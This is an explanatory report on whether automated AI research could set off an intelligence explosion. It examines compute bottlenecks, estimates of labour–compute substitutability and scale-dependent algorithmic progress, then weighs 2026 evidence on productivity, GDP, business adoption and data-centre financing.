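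Reviewers can like an idea that then fails. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both judgement and execution when AI tried to carry out whole projects. A model scored on its agreement with experts would also lose points whenever it disagreed with them, even if its judgement was better. To find out which judgement was right, someone would have to carry out both of the proposals being compared.

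## Is automated research limited by computing power?

Carrying out a research proposal takes computing power as well as judgement. A laboratory with a million automated researchers might have a million ideas to test but only enough computing power for a few hundred experiments a month. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this constraint one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. In the standard model, chips are used only to run AI researchers, and experiments need no computing power. In a real laboratory, the researchers and their experiments would have to share the chips. More chips would help, and AI revenue may pay for them, but then the explosion would no longer depend on software alone.

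The strength of the objection depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the computing power used for experiments. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips limits research, however many researchers there are. The table applies the usual formula to a laboratory whose research labour grows while its compute stays fixed. The laboratory spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute, roughly the share Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI.

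| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour | A software intelligence explosion requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2-fold | about 170-fold | no limit | r above 1 |
| 1 | 2.2-fold | 10-fold | no limit | r above 3 |
| 0.9 | 2-fold | 5.9-fold | 38-fold | ideas that get easier to find |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | ideas that get easier to find |
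| 0 | no change | no change | no change | ideas that get easier to find |

The last column follows from conditions that Whitfill and Wu derived in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If σ is above 1, the threshold for r is 1, as in the standard model. If σ equals 1, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by only a third of 1%, so the threshold rises to 3. Ho and Whitfill accept that this would put their estimates for language models below the threshold. If σ is below 1, research effort stops growing, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But a negative β would also let human researchers set off an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

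Even without self-sustaining acceleration, a laboratory with σ at 0.9 could end up doing 38 times as much research as before.

### Estimating σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Suppose the price of computing halves while wages stay the same. With σ at 2, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher. With σ at 0.5 it will use 41% more, and with σ at 0 it will change nothing. In general,

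ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu collected these figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The slope of the line through these points was 2.58, so labour and compute appeared to be easy to substitute.

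This version treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But an experiment that would have tested an idea properly for GPT-2 may be far too small to test one for GPT-4. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its leading models:

number of experiments = x · K/T

T is the compute used to train the released models, and x is how many times smaller a trial can be and still predict the full-sized result. If a trial a thousandth as large is enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would make labour and experiments strict complements.

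The same data support both results because the two versions measure different prices. The first uses the price of a unit of compute, and the second uses the price of a full-size experiment. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper while the leading training runs become 100 times larger, a full-size experiment costs 10 times as much as before. Compute's share of spending grew over the decade. On the first version's measure, companies were switching to an input that had become cheaper. On the second's, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

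Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, using raw compute | σ, using experiments near full size |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

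They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but in the first version, calculating prices differently moves σ from well above 1 to slightly below it, and 1 is the threshold that matters most for an explosion.

One argument for the second version is that taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. However, the second version's data are much weaker. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments the same at every company in every year (for a given x), so the estimate reflects only changes in staff numbers and can't show what happens when a company runs more or fewer experiments.

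The assumption also weakens the first version. Companies trained larger models partly because larger models worked better, but the regression attributes this growth to cheaper computing. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Even perfect data from those years would not resolve the question, because labour and compute were growing together and no company has tried multiplying its research labour a thousandfold on a fixed stock of chips.

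### How laboratories use their chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. About 10% went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, the generation of training data, basic research and models it never released. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last months of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from the likely number of chips, the length of training and the rental price.

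Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they tend to use chips less efficiently when jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs.

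On these figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on exploration as on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute. The error would not affect their estimates if the true ratio of research to training compute had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

An input can take most of a budget because nothing can replace it or because it is good value, so σ can't be inferred from a company devoting 90% of its compute to exploration. Companies also run some experiments because they don't know which ideas will work. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders could skip many experiments by copying what has already succeeded. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits this suggestion but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to test it. If it is right, AI that predicted results well might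 let a leading company skip many experiments too.

### Getting more from the same experiments

People who doubt the compute bottleneck usually reply that automated researchers would make better use of the chips. They could run smaller trials, write more efficient code and choose their experiments better, as the best models already do on some small problems.

In Whitfill and Wu's second version, smaller trials matter through x. A constant x has no effect on whether an explosion occurs. If AI kept getting better at predicting large results from small trials, x would rise, and the same chips could support more and more useful experiments. But x can't rise forever, because a trial has to be large enough for the effect to show up.

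The gains from better code also have a limit. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining runs reach 15% to 35% of the peak speed of these companies' chips. Perfect code could therefore make such a run only about three to seven times as fast. Experiments that use chips less efficiently have more room for improvement, but none can exceed the chips' peak speed.

Better algorithms are the most important reply because their effect can build up. If a discovery halves the compute needed to train a model of given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and also test twice as many models of that ability. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, since both inputs have doubled. Putting this into the standard equation gives

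dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · F(A · E, A · C)^λ

where F is research effort, E is the stock of chips used for experiments and C is the stock that runs AI researchers. Because doubling A doubles F, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), exactly as in the model without a compute bottleneck. The threshold for r is 1 again, even if σ is close to 0.

This reply works only if better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the necessary experiments. Researchers might have to test each idea on training runs as large as those of the leading models. A more efficient algorithm would make those models more capable, but a full-sized test would still take as many chips as before. So the disagreement is largely about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

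### Algorithms that need scale

Even if experiments required no compute, a fixed stock of chips could still limit progress. Some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a laboratory that can't expand its training runs might gain little from discovering them.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods to compare their efficiency. Most of the newer methods modestly reduced the computing power needed, by a factor that hardly changed with the size of the model. If the separate gains from four of these methods had multiplied, together they would have made training 3.4 times as efficient. They actually made it between 1.3 and 2.7 times as efficient, depending on how the gain was calculated.

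The benefit of moving to the transformer, by contrast, grew with scale. Its predecessor, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 26 times as much to reach a higher level. The other change whose benefit depended heavily on scale was correcting the balance between a model's size and its training data.

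Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the largest training runs of 2023 and estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012. Almost 90% of that gain, counted in doublings, came from the two scale-dependent changes. They estimated a gain of less than 100-fold for small models. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the difference as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of 58-fold and about 9,500-fold.

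Efficiency can appear to improve even when nobody is discovering anything. A company that adopts the transformer and then only makes its training runs larger will save more compute each year compared with an LSTM, even though it has made no progress over last year's transformer. Estimates of r count this apparent gain as a result of research. If the yearly efficiency gain was 1.5-fold instead of threefold, the r of 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill calculated for OpenAI would fall to 0.35.

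The frontier figures are extrapolated from experiments whose largest models had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, to leading models with many billions. If the advantage of transformers grew 25% slower or faster with scale than Gundlach and colleagues measured, the total gain would be 485-fold or almost 36,000-fold, respectively. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at 6,930-fold. Automated researchers that rely on small trials could run into the same problem, since a small error in a measured trend can become enormous at full size.

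Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again, to 1,000, adds nothing, because the laboratory lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000. In this model, automated research on a fixed stock of chips produces a burst of progress that ends when A reaches T.

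Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, in reply, that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods suited to small training runs, and they could not have tested methods that needed far more compute than they had. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for different improvements, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. If so, past progress at small scale is a poor guide to what a determined search could find. Researchers can't test this against the history of language models, because compute grew throughout it.

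Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that scale dependence could make an intelligence explosion either less or more likely. It could be less likely because scale dependence lowers estimates of past progress at fixed compute. It could be more likely because larger computers may open up new kinds of algorithms, so an explosion that began with much more compute than laboratories have today might benefit from many improvements that are now out of reach. Forethought also thinks Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated scale dependence. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are twice as efficient at any scale, but other studies have measured gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that were still rising with compute.

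There is less evidence about the training that follows pretraining, including practice on problems with checkable answers. Forethought expects this training to depend on scale too, since a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from its successes, but nobody has measured how strongly it does.

If most progress depends on scale, a legal limit on the size of training runs would also stay effective for longer than people have assumed. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after five years a run at the limit could match one that would have needed 243 times as much computing power when the limit was set. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, the figure is only 7.6 times.

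### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that statistics from past research are poor evidence on these questions and propose experiments instead. In one, a company would randomly give researchers different compute budgets and compare how many improvements they found. If those with small budgets did almost as well, compute would not be a tight limit. In another, researchers would check whether methods discovered in small training runs also work in large ones. Testing this at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford.

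Gundlach and colleagues have since done a small version of the second experiment, using eight older chips for three days. The first still seems not to have been done. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed results from experiments that randomise labour and compute among the data they would most like companies to produce. They acknowledge that such experiments would be expensive and suggest using AI researchers instead of people. A company could then give identical teams of agents different numbers of chips, and vary the number of agents separately.

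A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If labour and compute were strict complements and neither was in surplus, doubling only one would add no progress. The answers would still be opinions, and they would be about a doubling rather than the thousandfold increase that automation might bring.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, METR gave AI agents increasing amounts of money to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but stalled after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents could spend the money on experiments as well as thinking, so they seem to have run short of good ideas before they ran short of compute. By contrast, in *TasteVal*, which also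 used AI agents, better judgement replaced some experiments. Measuring σ would require varying labour and compute separately, which neither study did.

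## Does faster AI research lead to faster economic growth?

An AI that is very good at speeding up the training of language models may be of little use to a hospital or a building firm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps it produce goods and services. The research loop requires only narrow capability, so AI research could accelerate for some time while the economy grows at its usual pace.

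The distinction between the two is a simplification, because narrow progress would probably extend to other work whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. That work has economic value, but progress would be very uneven across the economy.

### When only research accelerates

Research accelerates under the same condition as before, which is that the effects of better algorithms on the pace of further algorithmic progress add up to more than 1. Broad capability is not part of that sum. For it to accelerate too, each percentage gain in algorithms must keep adding roughly as much to broad capability as earlier gains did. If that contribution shrinks faster than research speeds up, broad capability grows more and more slowly.

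Suppose the sum is 1.2. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then makes efficiency grow 15% faster. If further efficiency gains also contribute 19% less to broad capability after each doubling, broad capability grows 7% more slowly. After ten doublings, efficiency is growing four times as fast as at the start, and broad capability half as fast. If the contribution fell by only 5% with each doubling, both growth rates would rise.

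A lack of data might reduce the contribution of faster AI research to economic growth. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so larger versions of today's models may be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms. But other practical work may require data that AI companies don't have. A shortage of records of how nurses or electricians do their jobs would not slow research on training methods, but it would limit what the resulting models could do in a hospital or on a building site.

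Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could become broad. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples during use. The shortage of data would then matter much less.

### Growth spurts

Narrow progress can also fade if AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model depends on. In the earlier example of a training process with two necessary parts, if each part uses 50 units of computing power and AI repeatedly doubles the efficiency of one, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 75, then to 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1. Overall efficiency rises by 33% the first time, then by 20%, 11% and 6%, even though the efficiency of the improved part doubles each time. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

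A spurt can also end because an algorithm gets close to its natural limit. If the code that runs a model's calculations on a chip reaches 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, further research can at most double that efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still be far from their limits.

AI will probably help AI research most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster or getting better answers out of it. Checking a new model design takes far more resources. The first bursts of progress may therefore lower the price of work that AI can already do, which would help firms that already use AI but wouldn't enable AI to do new kinds of work.

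### Capability and output in late 2026

By late 2026 AI had settled famous problems in mathematics, where people or computers can check proofs. It had also become much better at paid work. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 model did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs. The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025.

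This is evidence against a purely narrow acceleration, because clients had paid people to do these projects. But the index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer. And when a model succeeds only 41% of the time, someone has to check which results are good enough to use.

The effect on the whole economy is much harder to see. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity growth looks different over other periods, as figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) show.

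| Period | Growth in output per hour, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before. But the later period begins about three years before the release of ChatGPT, and growth over the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. The 3.6% is for a single quarter, and quarterly figures change a lot. The bureau first put second-quarter growth at 1.4% and later revised it to 2.1%.

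In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries by how much of their work AI could affect, since its effect should appear first in the most exposed ones. Productivity seems to grow faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, than in construction or hospitality. However, the trends in all the groups have been fairly consistent over time, so the difference is not good evidence that AI has had an effect.

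### Building data centres and using them

American GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Part of this growth came from building data centres, which adds to GDP before anyone has used them to produce anything.

Construction raises growth only while spending on it is increasing. If a country spends 1% of its GDP on data centres one year and 2% the next, the extra spending adds about one percentage point to growth. If the country spends the same amount in the third year, that spending adds nothing to growth. Spending on imported equipment adds nothing even while it is increasing, because statisticians count the equipment as investment and then subtract it as an import.

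Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points, or about a third, of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The estimate already subtracts 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Knightley, of the bank ING, attributes half of the growth in the year ending in the second quarter to technology investment, but that figure does not subtract imports and includes technology unrelated to AI.

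In the third quarter, US investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while the whole economy grew at only 3.4%, according to the first official estimate in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Consumer spending, which is more than two-thirds of the economy, also grew quickly. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had new figures for software prices. These figures don't measure how much more businesses produce because they use AI.

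### Adoption by businesses

Executives report that AI has had very little effect on their firms so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) puts the average productivity gain at 0.29%.

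One reason is that people use AI for only a small part of the week. The executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and American employees in a companion survey for about 1.8 hours. If AI doubled what an employee got done in those 1.8 hours, the gain would still be only 4.5% of a 40-hour week. (An agent that keeps working after its user has turned to something else could add more.)

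The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so their forecasts don't account for models released later in 2026. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%. The American forecast amounts to almost 0.8 points a year, slightly more than the difference between productivity growth before and after 2019. That would be a considerable change for the American economy but far short of explosive growth.

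Starting to use AI is much easier than reorganising a business around it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 2,473 small-business owners, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. The owners had all taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably more interested in new methods than most small-business owners. Among those who used AI, 84% had not changed the size of their workforce because of it.

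Soto and colleagues distinguish the cost of running a model from the cost of connecting it to a firm's systems and changing how people work. The first is falling and fairly easy to observe, while the second is hard to measure and may be much larger. A model that can do an isolated task cheaply may therefore be too expensive to take over a whole process.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, with most firms mainly paying for subscriptions. They also found a gap between AI's apparent benefits and measured productivity, probably, they think, because the benefits take time to bring in revenue. A firm that uses AI to design a new product, for example, earns nothing from it until customers buy it. They see little sign that the typical firm is also buying a lot of new equipment for its workers, as it did in earlier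 waves of technology.

### Approval, liability and physical work

Even a firm that wants to use AI for everything may need permission, or a person to take responsibility for the result. Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a contract, and AI can write one in a minute. If the lawyer is liable for mistakes and needs two hours to check the AI's version, each lawyer can produce five times as many contracts. A better model won't increase that number unless it makes checking quicker, or clients and insurers come to accept unchecked work.

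Testing and approving a new product can take much longer than designing it. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test and approve. Designing it instantly would bring it to patients after eight years instead of ten. AI could also design many more drugs, but they would compete for the same laboratories, patients and regulators. AI might shorten the trials by choosing better drugs or predicting side effects, but researchers would still have to wait to see how patients respond.

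Physical work is another limit, because a language model can't do it without a machine. A 41.3% score on remote projects doesn't show how soon AI will be able to work in a factory. In American manufacturing, output per hour rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 3.6% for all businesses outside farming. One quarter is weak evidence, especially since productivity rose in factories that make durable goods and fell in the others.

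Any of these delays could also slow the research. If progress still depends on more computing power, and companies need revenue to pay for it, slow adoption means fewer chips for the next generation of models.

### Local opposition and financing

Residents can stop a data centre even when a company has the money to build it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

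The cancellations come to about $28 billion a year, which is still a small share of what companies plan to spend. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put big technology firms' infrastructure spending at $5 trillion from late 2025 to 2030, or about $1 trillion a year. The cancellation figure may understate the effect of the opposition, since it leaves out delays and projects that companies never proposed because they expected resistance. But a company can sometimes build a cancelled project somewhere else.

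Money could become a tighter limit. JPMorgan Chase estimates, according to Mint, that the industry would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to make that $5 trillion worthwhile. In late 2025, revenue was about $50 billion a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year. At that rate, it would reach $650 billion in a little over two years. If it grew by 50% a year, it would take more than six.

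Mint also reported that business use of AI had stopped growing in the autumn of 2025 and had fallen on one official measure. Soto and colleagues found that measure rising again by mid-2026. But revenue depends on how much firms pay for AI as well as how many use it.

For now, AI companies fund much of their expansion with investors' money instead of revenue. This lets AI research speed up before the rest of the economy has benefited, but it also makes the expansion depend on investors' expectations. In November 2026, after a sharp fall in AI-related shares, economists warned that business investment could slow as investors looked more closely at the value of AI companies, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026).

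In the longer run, spending on AI can't keep growing much faster than the economy. If a country spent 1% of its GDP on AI and tripled that spending every year, it would exceed the country's entire GDP in less than five years. Falling chip prices would allow computing power to grow faster than spending, but Cunningham and colleagues still list "running out of GDP" among the possible obstacles to acceleration. A narrow acceleration that needs ever more chips would therefore have to broaden enough to help pay for them. The condition for explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues derived includes this link, since it counts AI's effect on production as well as on research.

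### An early stage or lasting weak links

Soto and colleagues conclude that the American economy is still in a "buildout phase". This could be the start of a rapid change, since past technologies of similar importance raised measured productivity only years after firms began investing in them. In 1987, as Fortune recalls, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". About ten years later, American productivity growth picked up strongly. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* reports signs of a similar revival now. It estimates trend productivity growth at 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026, the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005, and reports early benefits at a few large firms that have gone furthest in using AI.

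The statistics may also miss some of what AI already contributes. If employees spend a month redesigning their work around AI, their hours count as an input, but the better process they create may not count as output. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit to users was much larger than the revenue of the companies that provide the chatbots.

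But the history of computers fits the other reading just as well. The productivity revival after Solow's remark lasted about eight years. Productivity then grew by only 1.5% a year until 2019, although computers kept improving. Jones expects weak links to delay the large gains from AI in the same way, for many decades if AI follows past trends. On this reading, even if AI could complete nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index, growth would still depend on approvals, physical work and the decisions people keep for themselves.

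The small effect so far is limited evidence that weak links will last, because few firms have used AI intensively enough to run into them. An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours a week does not yet know what limits the gains from using it all day. The rapid rise in AI's scores is also limited evidence for an early stage, since the scores measure what AI can do, not what firms can get from it.

The most useful data would come from firms that have already integrated AI fully. Suppose such a firm raises its output per worker by 20% in the first year. If the gain keeps growing with each new generation of models, the firm was at an early stage. If the gain stays at 20% while the models continue to improve, something else is limiting the firm's output, and its records may show what. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that link the use of AI in particular tasks to the output of a firm or industry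 over several generations of models.

Soto and colleagues suggest signs to look for in public statistics. Productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI could pull further ahead of growth in other industries. Higher productivity could start to follow firms' investment. There could also be a lasting change in employment among the workers most exposed to AI. Early evidence suggests that, among these workers, firms are hiring fewer young people but not dismissing more of them. Fewer hires alone wouldn't be conclusive, because firms may also cut hiring when they expect gains from AI that never come.

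National productivity figures will take longer to show a difference. If AI added half a percentage point to yearly growth, that would be less than the 0.7-point revision to the figure for the second quarter of 2026. Distinguishing it from ordinary variation would take several years of data, and AI models would have changed many times by then.
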